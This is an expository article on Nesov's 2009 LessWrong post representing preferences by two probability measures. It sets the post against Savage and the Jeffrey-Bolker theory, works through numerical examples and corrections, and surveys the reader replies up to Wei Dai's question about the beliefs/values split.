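# Nesov's "Bayesian Utility": representing preferences by two probability measures

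## Before 2009: how probability and utility were derived from preferences

"Bayesian Utility" is a short post that Vladimir Nesov published in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. It is about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. Decision theorists usually describe what such an agent believes with a probability distribution and what it wants with a utility function. Nesov argued that two probability measures describe the agent equally well, and that one can mix them until neither is clearly "belief" or "value". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker had reached a very similar result in the 1960s, though Nesov does not mention them in the post. They were working on the older problem of how much of an agent's beliefs and desires one can recover from its preferences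 alone.

### Events, measures and expected utility

An *outcome* is one complete way that things could turn out, and an *event* is a set of outcomes, such as "it rains". Actions are events too. For example, "she takes an umbrella" is the set of all outcomes in which she takes one. A *measure* assigns a number to each event, and the number for a union of non-overlapping events is the sum of their numbers. A *probability measure*, written P, has no negative values and assigns 1 to the set of all outcomes. The *conditional probability* of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), the share of A's probability that falls inside B. The *expected utility* of an event A, written U(A), is the average utility of the outcomes in A, weighted by their probability given A.

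Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, imagine a researcher, Eve, who has sent a paper to a journal. The journal will reject it, ask for a revision or accept it. If each result has probability 1/3 and Eve's utilities are 0, 1/2 and 1 respectively, the event "the journal does not reject the paper" has expected utility (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1)/(2/3) = 3/4.

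Eve may also prefer one editor to another. Suppose that Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the editor. Alice accepts half the papers she handles, asks for a revision of a third and rejects a sixth. Bob accepts a sixth, asks for a revision of a third and rejects half. "Alice handles the paper" has expected utility 1/2 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and "Bob handles the paper" has 1/3. Eve would be glad to learn that Alice is the editor, but only because Alice is more likely to accept the paper.

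We can compute Eve's *preference order*, her ranking of events from better to worse, from P and U using only arithmetic. The theorems below start with a preference order and derive probabilities and utilities from it.

### Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived only utility from preferences. Their agent ranks lotteries, such as a 3/4 chance of one prize and a 1/4 chance of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives their conditions as follows: the agent can compare any two lotteries, its comparisons never run in a circle, no prize is so bad that even a tiny chance of it rules a lottery out (continuity), and whatever two lotteries have in common makes no difference to which is better (independence). An agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it were maximising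 expected utility. Its utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, which also distinguish the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived probabilities from preferences instead of taking them as given. He separated *states* of the world, which the agent is unsure about and cannot control, from *consequences*, which it cares about. An act is a function from states to consequences. For example, going out without an umbrella leads to a miserable walk if it rains and a very comfortable one if it does not. From a ranking of all such functions, Savage derived a utility function and a single probability measure over the states. The probabilities come from preferences between bets. If an agent prefers winning a prize when a coin lands heads to winning the same prize when it lands tails, it presumably thinks heads more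 likely, provided that the prize is worth as much to it after heads as after tails.

The result depends on that proviso, but Karni (2008) argued in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that preferences cannot establish it. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if it stays dry. They may give each kind of weather probability 1/2 and value money equally in both, or they may give rain probability 2/3 and value money half as much when it rains. Only the product of probability and utility in each state affects the choice, and the two products are equal in both cases. More generally, Karni multiplies the probability of each state s by a positive number γ(s), rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1, and divides the utility of every consequence in s by γ(s). This leaves all preferences among acts unchanged.

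Savage's axioms guarantee that a better consequence is better in every state, but not that it is better by the same amount. The uniqueness of his P therefore depends on the convention that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, adds that one could ascribe the same uniform probabilities to all Savage agents, however differently they behave, and attribute every difference between them to utility. Karni's remedy was a richer set of choices, in which the agent's actions influence what happens and its plans can depend on what it observes. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that the problem can be solved even for an agent with no such influence.

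Savage also requires the agent to rank every act, meaning every function from states to consequences, including acts that make no sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, if "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather" is a consequence, then some act produces it in a state where the weather is cold.

### The Jeffrey-Bolker framework

Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) drops the division into acts, states and consequences. The agent instead ranks propositions. A proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so it is an event in the sense above. A single ranking includes "It rains", "the journal accepts the paper" and "Eve sends the paper elsewhere". Propositions like the last one differ from the others only in that Eve can make them true.

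If A1, …, An are mutually exclusive ways for A to be true that together exhaust A, then

U(A) = U(A1)·P(A1 | A) + … + U(An)·P(An | A).

Each Ai may itself be a gamble. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, takes Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. How good the swim is depends on the chance of cramp, how good a swim with cramp is depends on the chance of drowning, and so on. This regress never reaches consequences whose utility doesn't depend on probabilities. The agent also doesn't have to imagine that a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather, as it might in Savage's framework, because propositions keep their own probabilities when joined with "or".

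This has a drawback, which Broome illustrates with a prisoners' dilemma between twins. You each get 5 if you both act nice and 1 if you both act nasty. If only one of you acts nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. The twins think alike, so suppose yours matches you with probability 0.9. Acting nice then has expected utility 4.5 and acting nasty 1.6, so the theory recommends acting nice, although acting nasty gets you more whatever your twin does. Your niceness is evidence of hers but does not cause it. Broome grants that most people would call this advice wrong. He defends the theory instead as an account of valuation, because news that you were about to act nice really would be good news.

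Bolker worked out the conditions a ranking must meet for some P and U to fit it. The ranking must be complete, transitive and, in a technical sense, continuous, and it must obey two axioms specific to this theory.

*Averaging* concerns propositions A and B that cannot both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them; if it is indifferent between them, "A or B" ranks level with both. For Eve, learning that the journal has either accepted or rejected the paper is better than learning that the paper was rejected and worse than learning that it was accepted. Broome points out that averaging is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, which covers mixtures in any proportions.

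*Impartiality* is less transparent and is easiest to understand through a test of equal probability. Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B, and C is a better proposition incompatible with both. If A is less probable than B, C makes up a larger share of "A or C" than of "B or C", so the agent prefers "A or C". It is indifferent between the two exactly when A and B are equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result for every such C, better or worse, that is not ranked level with A and B. For example, "Alice asks for a revision" and "Bob asks for a revision" each have utility 1/2 and probability 1/6. Either one has utility 5/6 when joined by "or" to "the journal accepts the paper", and 1/6 when joined to "the journal rejects the paper".

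Jeffrey was frank about why he assumed impartiality, writing that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome objects that the explanation of the axiom is circular, because it assumes that utilities average by probability, which the theorem is supposed to prove. But he finds Savage no better off, since Savage needs a similar axiom, that the size of the prize does not affect which event an agent prefers to bet on. In notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) compared the impartiality axiom of *The Logic of Decision* to the parallel postulate in geometry and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". On his account, the rankings that satisfy averaging alone are still well behaved, and impartiality picks out the ones that come from two measures.

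The theorem itself goes back to Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, interpreted it for Jeffrey's theory. In Broome's statement the propositions form a complete atomless Boolean algebra. Roughly, one can always combine propositions with "not" and "or", and one can always split a possible proposition into more specific ones, for instance by adding how some coin would land. If a ranking of these propositions, leaving out the impossible one, meets the conditions above, there is a probability measure P and a *signed measure* V, one that may take negative values, such that the agent ranks A at least as high as B exactly when

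V(A)/P(A) ≥ V(B)/P(B).

V(A) is the probability P(A) times the expected utility U(A). Broome considers V only a convenient construction. Nesov's second measure, Q, is V with utility scaled so that V is also a probability measure.

### How far the ranking fixes probability and utility

Savage got one P. Bolker did not. By his uniqueness theorem, again in Broome's statement, a second pair (P′, U′) represents the same ranking as (P, U) if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

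P′ = P(cU + d) and U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d),

with ad − bc > 0, with cU + d > 0 for every proposition, and with cU + d = 1 for the whole space, so that the new probabilities still total 1. In terms of the measures this is simpler: V′ = aV + bP and P′ = cV + dP. Each new measure is a weighted sum of the old ones.

One can check directly that the ranking survives. For any A and B, a little algebra gives

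U′(A) − U′(B) = (ad − bc)(U(A) − U(B)) / [(cU(A) + d)(cU(B) + d)].

The factor ad − bc and both terms in the denominator are positive, so the two differences always have the same sign.

Eve's case shows how much can change. Samet and Schmeidler give a second pair for the three verdicts, which is what the formula yields for a = 3/2, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 1/2. Here it is with the editors included:

| Event | P | U | P′ | U′ |
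|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal rejects | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Bob handles the paper | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 3/5 |
| Journal asks for a revision | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Whole space | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Alice handles the paper | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/12 | 6/7 |
| Journal accepts | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The order is the same in both utility columns, but the second Eve is more hopeful, and the difference in utility between revision and acceptance is smaller for her. The two versions also disagree about which events are more likely. Rejection is more probable than "Alice accepts the paper" under P (1/3 against 1/4) but less probable under P′ (1/6 against 3/8). Some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable because, as Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory*, two probability functions on an infinite domain like Bolker's are identical if they put all propositions in the same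 order of probability.

In this example, c must be strictly between −2 and 2, so the probability of acceptance can be any value between 0 and 2/3. The probability of a revision stays at 1/3, because a revision has the same utility as the whole space, where cU + d is 1. P′ multiplies the probabilities of all events of equal utility by the same factor, so their relative probabilities never change. This fits the impartiality test, which compares only events that the agent already ranks equally.

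Jeffrey's theory also leaves much less freedom than Karni found in Savage's framework. Karni could rescale each state by nearly any positive γ(s), because only the product of probability and utility affects the choice between Savage's acts. In Jeffrey's theory, probability also appears by itself in the denominator, so the only rescaling that works is cU + d. After the zero and unit of utility are fixed, one number remains free.

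Even that number disappears if U is unbounded above and below, because cU + d can then stay positive everywhere only when c = 0. Then d = 1, P′ = P, and U′ = aU + b with a positive, which is the same uniqueness that Savage claimed. Savage's theory cannot allow such utilities, because one could build a gamble of infinite value from ever better prizes, as in the St. Petersburg paradox. Jeffrey's theory can, because his agent cannot attach chosen probabilities to prizes. A utility function that is unbounded on only one side does not give this uniqueness, because a suitable choice of coefficients turns it into a bounded one. Broome admits to not knowing what distinguishes the doubly unbounded case in terms of the preferences themselves. Jeffrey had given a necessary and sufficient condition, but Broome found it "intuitively opaque".

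Preferences do not determine a unique probability measure P in Jeffrey's theory. Economists who hold that behaviour reveals only preferences consider this a serious defect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may be a main reason why they have largely ignored Jeffrey. The philosopher James Joyce disagrees. He thinks reasonable conditions on preference should not be expected to determine a person's beliefs, and that Savage's theory does so only by assuming too much. To get a unique P, Joyce adds conditions on the agent's judgements of which propositions are more probable, while Richard Bradley adds conditional propositions ("if A, then B") to the things ranked. Samet and Schmeidler put consequences back into the description of each state and recover probability and utility from a ranking of events. With one fixed act, many pairs of probability and utility still fit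 the ranking, but consistent rankings across many acts determine a single pair, up to the zero and unit of utility.

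## The 2009 post: the argument step by step

Nesov posted "Bayesian Utility: Representing Preference by Probability Measures" on 27 July 2009, according to the archive of GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. Nesov starts from a probability distribution and a utility function and rewrites them as two probability measures, whereas Bolker started from a ranking of events and proved that two measures can represent it. Nesov's argument needs only school algebra, and an example with three outcomes is enough to follow most of it.

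### From utility to a second measure

Nesov assumes a finite number of outcomes, each with a probability above zero, so every event containing at least one outcome has an expected utility. Let outcomes 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and suppose the agent's utilities for them are −1, 5 and 20. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can add 5 to each utility to get 4, 10 and 25, which are all positive. Their probability-weighted average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 10, and dividing by 10 gives u = (0.4, 1, 2.5), which has an average of 1. This always works for a finite set of outcomes, because one of them has the lowest utility and adding a large enough constant makes it positive.

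Now multiply each outcome's probability by its utility:

q(x) = p(x)·u(x), so q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

These numbers are positive and sum to 1, so they define a second probability measure, Q. Nesov tentatively names it "shouldness". In the weighted average that gives an event A its expected utility, the sum of p(x)·u(x) on top is now Q(A) and the sum of p(x) below it is P(A), so

EU(A) = Q(A)/P(A).

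For the event {1, 2}, this is (0.2 + 0.3)/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. Here are all seven events, from best to worst:

| Event | P | Q | EU = Q/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3} | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| {2, 3} | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| {2} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| {1} | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Q(A) is the share of the agent's total expected utility that comes from A. Outcome 3 has a fifth of the probability but contributes half the expected utility, so learning that it will happen is very good news. The events {2} and {1, 3} are *neutral*, meaning they have the same expected utility as the whole space, so learning of them is neither good nor bad news.

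The rewriting loses no information, since dividing q(x) by p(x) gives back u(x). In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker likewise observes that any two of probability, value (his counterpart of Q) and expected utility determine the third. He too takes probability and value as the basic pair.

Q depends on the choice of zero for utility. If one adds 2 instead of 5 to the original utilities, they become 1, 7 and 22, with an average of 7, and q becomes about (0.07, 0.30, 0.63), but the ranking of events stays the same. Q also doesn't have to sum to 1. Doubling it would double every ratio in the table and leave the order unchanged, as Nesov points out.

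### Updating both measures

Nesov sees the advantage of this form in putting probability and utility "on equal footing", because the agent can update both by the same rule. Conditional shouldness has the same form as conditional probability:

Q(A | B) = Q(A and B)/Q(B).

He then writes EU(A | B) = Q(A | B)/P(A | B). Taken literally, this equation is off by a factor. Substituting the two definitions gives

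Q(A | B)/P(A | B) = EU(A and B)/EU(B),

which is the expected utility of A given B, divided by the expected utility of B.

Suppose the agent learns that outcome 1 will not happen, so that B is {2, 3}. The probabilities of outcomes 2 and 3 become 0.6 and 0.4, and their shares of Q become 0.375 and 0.625. The ratios of Q to probability are now 0.625 and 1.5625, which are the earlier utilities, 1 and 2.5, each divided by EU(B) = 1.6.

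The factor does not affect the order of events compared given the same B, because dividing every ratio by the same positive number preserves their order. Comparing ratios across different pieces of information, however, would be misleading. Outcome 2 has a ratio of 0.625 when the only alternative is outcome 3, and 1.6 when the only alternative is outcome 1, though the agent values it equally in both cases. Updating Q resets the scale so that the agent's present situation always has the value 1, but does not change what the agent wants.

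### Mixing the measures

Nesov also draws each event as an arrow from the origin, with P on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical one. The slope of the arrow is the event's expected utility, so events with steeper arrows are better. The arrow for a union of two non-overlapping events is the sum of their arrows. For example, {1} at (0.5, 0.2) and {3} at (0.2, 0.5) add up to {1, 3} at (0.7, 0.7). Its slope lies between theirs, as Jeffrey and Bolker's averaging axiom requires.

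Only the order of the slopes matters to the agent's choices, and many other pairs of measures produce the same order. In Nesov's words, "there is nothing inherently 'epistemic' about P". He therefore mixes the two measures into a new pair:

p′ = αp + (1 − β)q

q′ = βq + (1 − α)p

He allows the coefficients to be negative or greater than 1 as long as every p′ and q′ stays positive, and he gives α > β as the condition for keeping the preference order. That condition is wrong for these formulas, as one can check with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2:

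| Outcome | p′ | q′ | q′/p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The worst outcome has become the best. To find the right condition, note that A has a higher ratio than B under the new measures exactly when Q′(A)P′(B) − Q′(B)P′(A) is positive. Multiplying out and cancelling gives

Q′(A)P′(B) − Q′(B)P′(A) = (α + β − 1)·[Q(A)P(B) − Q(B)P(A)].

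The order therefore stays the same when α + β > 1 and reverses when α + β < 1. When the sum is exactly 1, all events have the same ratio, so the agent is indifferent among them. The condition α > β isn't necessary either, since α = 0.6 and β = 0.8 also preserve the order.

This is probably a slip in writing out the formulas, since α > β is exactly right for a very similar pair:

p′ = αp + (1 − α)q

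q′ = βp + (1 − β)q

Here the factor in front of the bracket is α − β. The weights in each line also sum to 1, so p′ and q′ are again probability measures. In the printed version, p′ totals 1 only when α = β, which Nesov's own condition excludes. With the corrected formulas, α = 0.8 and β = 0.3 give:

| Outcome | p | p′ | q | q′ | q/p | q′/p′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
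| 2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 2.5 | 1.58 |

The corrected formulas are Bolker's transformation from the 1960s, restricted to pairs in which both measures total 1. Bolker's condition, which Broome states as ad − bc > 0, becomes α > β. Abram Demski's LessWrong post *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex* (2018) states the condition in terms of the diagram, where any linear transformation is allowed, including a rotation, as long as it does not reflect the plane.

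The familiar freedom to move the zero of utility is the special case α = 1, in which P stays as it is and only Q changes. Other values of α change the probabilities too. Since q(x) = p(x)·u(x), the first of the corrected formulas says that

p′(x) = p(x)·[α + (1 − α)u(x)].

When α is below 1, outcomes that are better than average gain probability and worse ones lose it. When α is above 1, the reverse happens. In this example, the probabilities are all positive only if α is between −2/3 and 5/3. As α increases over that range, the probability of outcome 3 falls from just under 0.7 to just above 0. The same preferences therefore fit both an agent who thinks the best outcome is more likely than not and an agent who thinks it is almost impossible.

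Outcome 2 keeps its probability of 0.3 because its utility is 1, which makes the bracket equal 1 whatever α is. Every neutral event also keeps its probability, since if Q(A) = P(A), then P′(A) = αP(A) + (1 − α)P(A) = P(A). For example, the event {1, 3} stays at 0.7 even though outcome 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.44 and outcome 3 rises from 0.2 to 0.26. Eve's chance of a request for revision stayed at 1/3 for the same reason.

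These fixed probabilities matter in Broome's work on social preferences. Suppose that each person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms, and that society prefers whatever everyone prefers. Given a mild assumption that people's preferences are independent of each other, Broome proves that people and society must agree on the probability of any proposition that everyone finds neutral. Their probabilities for other propositions may differ in ways that mixing cannot remove.

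Nesov shows that mixing preserves the preference order. He does not show that every pair of measures with the same order comes from mixing, and with only three outcomes that claim is false. The measures p = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and q = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) rank all seven events as the table above does, but they give outcome 2 a probability of 0.4, which mixing cannot do. A ranking of seven events is too little information to determine the measures up to mixing. Bolker's theorem avoids the problem by requiring that every event can be split into smaller ones, which supplies infinitely many more comparisons.

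### Exchanging the two roles

In a comment under the post, Nesov swaps the measures, so that Q is the prior and P is the second measure. The utility of an outcome is then p(x)/q(x), or 1/u(x), which makes the three utilities 2.5, 1 and 0.4. This reverses the ranking of the outcomes, so an agent described this way would have to minimise expected utility, or change the sign and maximise −1/u.

In the example, the new utilities are −2.5, −1 and −0.4, and the new probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The event {2, 3} has expected utility (0.3 × −1 + 0.5 × −0.4)/0.8 = −0.625, while {1, 2} has −1.6. The agent still prefers {2, 3} to {1, 2}, and the rest of the ranking is also unchanged.

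Adding 3 to each utility removes the negative numbers, and dividing by 2 then gives 0.25, 1 and 1.3. Multiplying these by the new probabilities gives the new second measure, (0.05, 0.3, 0.65). The corrected mixing formulas produce the same pair of measures for α = 0 and β = −0.5, so the swap is a case of mixing, followed by a choice of zero and unit.

Nesov concludes that the two distributions are conceptually "interchangeable". This is right, except that swapping P and Q without the minus sign reverses every preference. He also notes that either measure may take negative values as long as the other stays positive. If P goes negative, however, one has to rank events by the angle of their arrows instead of the ratio Q/P, which jumps from large positive to large negative values as an arrow passes the vertical.

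### Why a fixed prior cannot fit every preference

The last example in the post, which Nesov added after readers had started commenting, shows that if P is fixed, varying the utilities cannot produce every preference order. Probability is therefore not entirely a matter of taste, although mixing makes it look like one.

Suppose three outcomes a, b and c are equally probable, and an agent prefers a to b and b to c. The expected utility of {a, c} is the average of u(a) and u(c), and that of {b, c} is the average of u(b) and u(c). Since u(a) is greater than u(b), the agent must prefer {a, c} to {b, c}, whichever utility function represents its preferences among the three outcomes.

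Agents with other probabilities can rank them that way. Nesov gives a case with (P, Q) coordinates (0, 1/4) for a, (1/2, 3/4) for b and (1/2, 0) for c. The ratio for {a, c} is then 1/2 and the ratio for {b, c} is 3/4. But a has probability zero here, which his own set-up rules out and which he allows "for simplicity". The point doesn't depend on zeros. Let p = (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) and u = (4, 3, 1):

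| Event | P | EU |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.1 | 4 |
| {b} | 0.45 | 3 |
| {b, c} | 0.9 | 2 |
| {a, c} | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| {c} | 0.45 | 1 |

Outcome a is the best of the three, but it is so improbable that "a or c" mostly means c.

This ranking excludes far more than the uniform prior. One can write the expected utility of {a, c} as

u(c) + [u(a) − u(c)]·P(a)/(P(a) + P(c)),

and that of {b, c} in the same way, with b in place of a. The bracket is larger for a than for b. If a were also at least as probable as b, the fraction would be at least as large too, and {a, c} would come out ahead. So every prior that fits these preferences makes a less probable than b. Mixing cannot get around this: over all the mixtures that keep the probabilities positive, a's probability stays below 1/4 and b's stays above it.

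The reasoning is close to the test of equal probability behind Jeffrey and Bolker's impartiality axiom. That test compares events that the agent ranks equally, and Samet and Schmeidler define "more likely" by it. Nesov's agent ranks a above b, so if it prefers {b, c} to {a, c}, b must be more probable than a, but if it prefers {a, c}, the reason may just be that a is better. Nesov doesn't have to assume impartiality, because the two measures he begins with guarantee it.

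### "No simple morality, no simple probability"

Nesov added this example together with a final paragraph, which he related to the debate about where priors come from. A prior is the probability measure an agent holds before taking its observations into account, so those observations cannot justify it. He argues that choosing a prior is in general "the problem of formalizing preference". Someone who works with probabilities alone is handling "half of preference" and cannot complete the task without also formalising values. He concludes "No simple morality, no simple probability", because values are very complicated.

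The algebra supports part of this. Given a complete ranking of events, some priors fit it when combined with a suitable utility function, while others don't fit it with any utility function. For example, no utility function combined with a uniform prior fits the ranking of the agent in the last table. Knowing whether a prior is admissible therefore requires knowing something about the ranking, which depends on what the agent values.

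Nesov also assumes that the preference order comes first and that the prior is there to help represent it. He made this explicit in January 2012 on a discussion page of the LessWrong wiki. Another user had written that people have no choice about their posterior probabilities, which follow from their priors, but can have whatever utility function they like. Nesov replied that the utility function "is like prior, it's not something you can change", because it is part of the statement of the problem. A statistician could reject this view and still accept all the equations, holding instead that the prior should meet some standard of reasonable belief. An agent whose preferences rule out every reasonable prior would then have flawed preferences.

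The step from complicated values to complicated probabilities is weaker still, because complicated values do not by themselves require a complicated prior. A uniform prior over a million outcomes is about as simple as a prior can be, and one can combine it with any utility function on those outcomes, however complicated. A simple prior can fail to fit an agent's preferences, as the uniform one did for a, b and c, but whether every simple prior fails for human preferences depends on what those preferences are.

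## The first replies, 2009 and 2010: are beliefs and values really separate?

GreaterWrong lists 37 comments under "Bayesian Utility". Several commenters doubted that the set-up could describe real choices, and others doubted that it implied anything about priors.

### Actions as events

A user called JGWeissman objected to the way Nesov represents actions. In Nesov's formula, choosing an event removes the outcomes outside it and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. But suppose two outcomes each have probability 0.5, and an action changes their probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8. The action rules out neither outcome, so it seems that no set of outcomes can represent it.

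Nesov replied that these outcomes were too coarse. A complete outcome also includes whether the agent takes the action, which gives four outcomes instead of two:

| Outcome | Does the agent act? | Result | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | yes | O1 | 0.1 |
| x2 | no | O1 | 0.4 |
| x3 | yes | O2 | 0.4 |
| x4 | no | O2 | 0.1 |

O1 and O2 still have probability 0.5 each. The action is the event A = {x1, x3}, which also has probability 0.5, so P(O1 | A) = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and P(O2 | A) = 0.8. These are JGWeissman's numbers. The action does rule out two outcomes, x2 and x4.

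To apply the second measure, let O1 have utility 0.5 and O2 have utility 1.5. Then q = (0.05, 0.2, 0.6, 0.15) and Q(A) = 0.65, so acting has expected utility 0.65/0.5 = 1.3 and not acting has 0.7. A later reader of the post called this ratio a "score multiplier". By acting, the agent keeps half of the probability but 65% of the expected utility, which multiplies its expected utility by 1.3.

Nesov said this treatment was not novel, and Jeffrey had indeed treated acts the same way. It requires the agent to assign a probability to its own action. When a commenter asked how to calculate P(A), Nesov answered that it is the probability of an event like any other. Its exact value doesn't affect this choice. If P(A) were 0.9 and the conditional probabilities stayed the same, acting would still have expected utility 1.3 and not acting 0.7. Mixing does change P(A), however. With α = 0.5 in the corrected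 formulas, it rises from 0.5 to 0.575, and the probability of O2 given A rises from 0.8 to 0.87.

A bigger problem, which Broome's example of the twins already raised, is that this method judges an action by conditioning on it, as *evidential decision theory* does. *Causal decision theory* judges an action only by what it brings about. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the causal formula as

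U(A) = Σ P(K)·u(A, K),

where each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does.

Suppose that A is taking a daily walk and O2 is being healthy next year. If walking makes people healthy, both theories recommend it. Now suppose that a person's constitution alone determines their health, and that people with a good constitution also like walking. There are then two dependency hypotheses, "healthy whatever I do" and "ill whatever I do", each with probability 0.5. Walking and staying at home both have a causal expected utility of 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If walking is also slightly unpleasant, which lowers its utility by 0.1, its causal expected utility is 0.9 and the causal theorist stays at home. The evidential theorist compares 1.2 for walking with 0.7 for staying at home, and goes for a walk.

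The four probabilities are the same in both stories, so P and Q don't show what causes what. A causal decision theorist would accept Nesov's sample space but deny that Q(A)/P(A) measures how good it is to do A. There is also no P(A) to divide by in the causal formula, so if utility may depend on K, the formula leaves the larger freedom that Karni found in Savage's framework.

### What if most events are not available actions?

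Nesov had shown that some rankings of events do not fit a uniform prior, whatever the utilities. Another commenter pointed out that most sets of outcomes are not actions anyone could take, and thought a fixed prior might therefore still fit every ranking of the available actions.

For a single decision this is correct. The agent's options are mutually exclusive, so we can give all the outcomes within an option the same utility, choosing higher numbers for better options. Each option's expected utility is then that number under any prior that gives every option nonzero probability. This result doesn't apply to Nesov's example, because {a, c} and {b, c} share an outcome and so cannot be rival options in one decision.

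The argument assumes that utility can depend on the action itself. If utility can depend only on the result, the prior matters again. In the four-outcome example, an agent that prefers O2 to O1 must then prefer acting to not acting, because acting makes O2 more likely.

Nesov granted that a given prior might happen to be adequate, but called the lack of any guarantee "a red flag". He also argued that it is hard to say which actions are possible. An agent that can pick its best strategy will never follow the others, so it doesn't matter how it ranks them. This seems to help the commenter more than Nesov, since a prior that has to fit only the best strategy is even less constrained. The commenter answered that the model contains no information about which events are actions, so one can only postulate which ones are.

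Jeffrey's theory offers a better defence, because it also ranks propositions that the agent cannot make true, and a fixed prior does constrain that ranking. But choices alone no longer reveal the whole ranking, so we need another way to find out which news the agent would welcome.

### Is mixing trivial?

Some readers were also unimpressed by mixing. One argued that it trivially preserves a ranking, since any monotonic function does. This is true if only the order of the numbers matters, but Nesov also needs the numbers to be ratios of two measures.

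The agent with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and u = (0.4, 1, 2.5) shows the difference. Its best event is {3}, with expected utility 2.5. Raising that number to 10 and leaving the other six alone keeps the order, but no pair of measures produces the new list:

- {1, 2} is at 0.625, between 0.4 and 1, which requires outcome 1 to be 5/3 times as probable as outcome 2.
- {2, 3} is at 1.6, between 1 and 10, which requires outcome 2 to be 14 times as probable as outcome 3.
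- Outcome 1 must therefore be about 23 times as probable as outcome 3. But {1, 3} is at 1, between 0.4 and 10, which requires it to be 15 times as probable.

In Bolker's setting, only his transformation of U, (aU + b)/(cU + d), works.

Another commenter came close to this general form by asking why Nesov didn't allow any matrix with non-negative entries and a positive determinant. The determinant condition is Bolker's ad − bc > 0. For the formulas as printed in the post, the determinant is α + β − 1, so checking it would have shown that the condition α > β was wrong. Nesov replied only that the resulting p and q had to stay positive, which allows more matrices than requiring non-negative entries does.

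Someone else suggested restating the post with the Radon–Nikodym theorem. The theorem says, roughly, that if Q is zero for every event where P is zero, then Q has a density with respect to P, meaning a function whose P-weighted total over any event A is Q(A). That density is the utility function. The restatement extends Nesov's construction from finite sets of outcomes to infinite ones.

### The objection to "No simple probability"

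One reader liked the transformation but thought the conclusion, "No simple morality, no simple probability", did not follow. The reader argued that Nesov had built utility into a new quantity, called it "probability", and then observed that it can't be found without knowing the utilities. In the reader's view, this did not affect ordinary probabilities or the ways of choosing ordinary priors.

Nesov answered that the argument was about ordinary priors, which no utility function can "patch" if they are wrong. He conceded that this had little to do with the two-measure representation, though the representation made it easy to demonstrate. Another commenter did not see why it would be rational to choose beliefs to suit a subjective preference order. Nesov replied that some priors are "inherently incorrect for human preference".

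The critics thought of a prior as a starting point for learning about the world, not as part of a description of someone's preferences. One commenter, who worked on learning, suggested that Nesov replace "prior" with "probability" throughout.

One commenter also objected to the premise that human values are very complicated. The utility function of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had 8,000 parts, but the commenter argued that someone who lost all of them could build a comparable machine just by knowing that it was meant to win at chess. Human values, on this view, might likewise be implementation details for coping with limited resources. The comparison works only if some equally simple aim lies behind human values, which people who call them complicated deny.

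### Wei Dai asks why we have this representation

Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, took up the problem in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, dated 20 October 2009 on GreaterWrong. Citing Nesov, Dai asked why people have the particular representation they do if mixing can obscure which measure is "beliefs" and which is "values". He thought the division could be an accident of human evolution and not a feature of all rational minds, though he did not claim this was likely.

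Dai illustrated why the answer matters with Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Under CEV, an AI would work out what an ideal humanity would prefer, partly by correcting people's wrong beliefs, but it would treat their values with much more respect. This requires there to be a fact about which part of a preference is belief.

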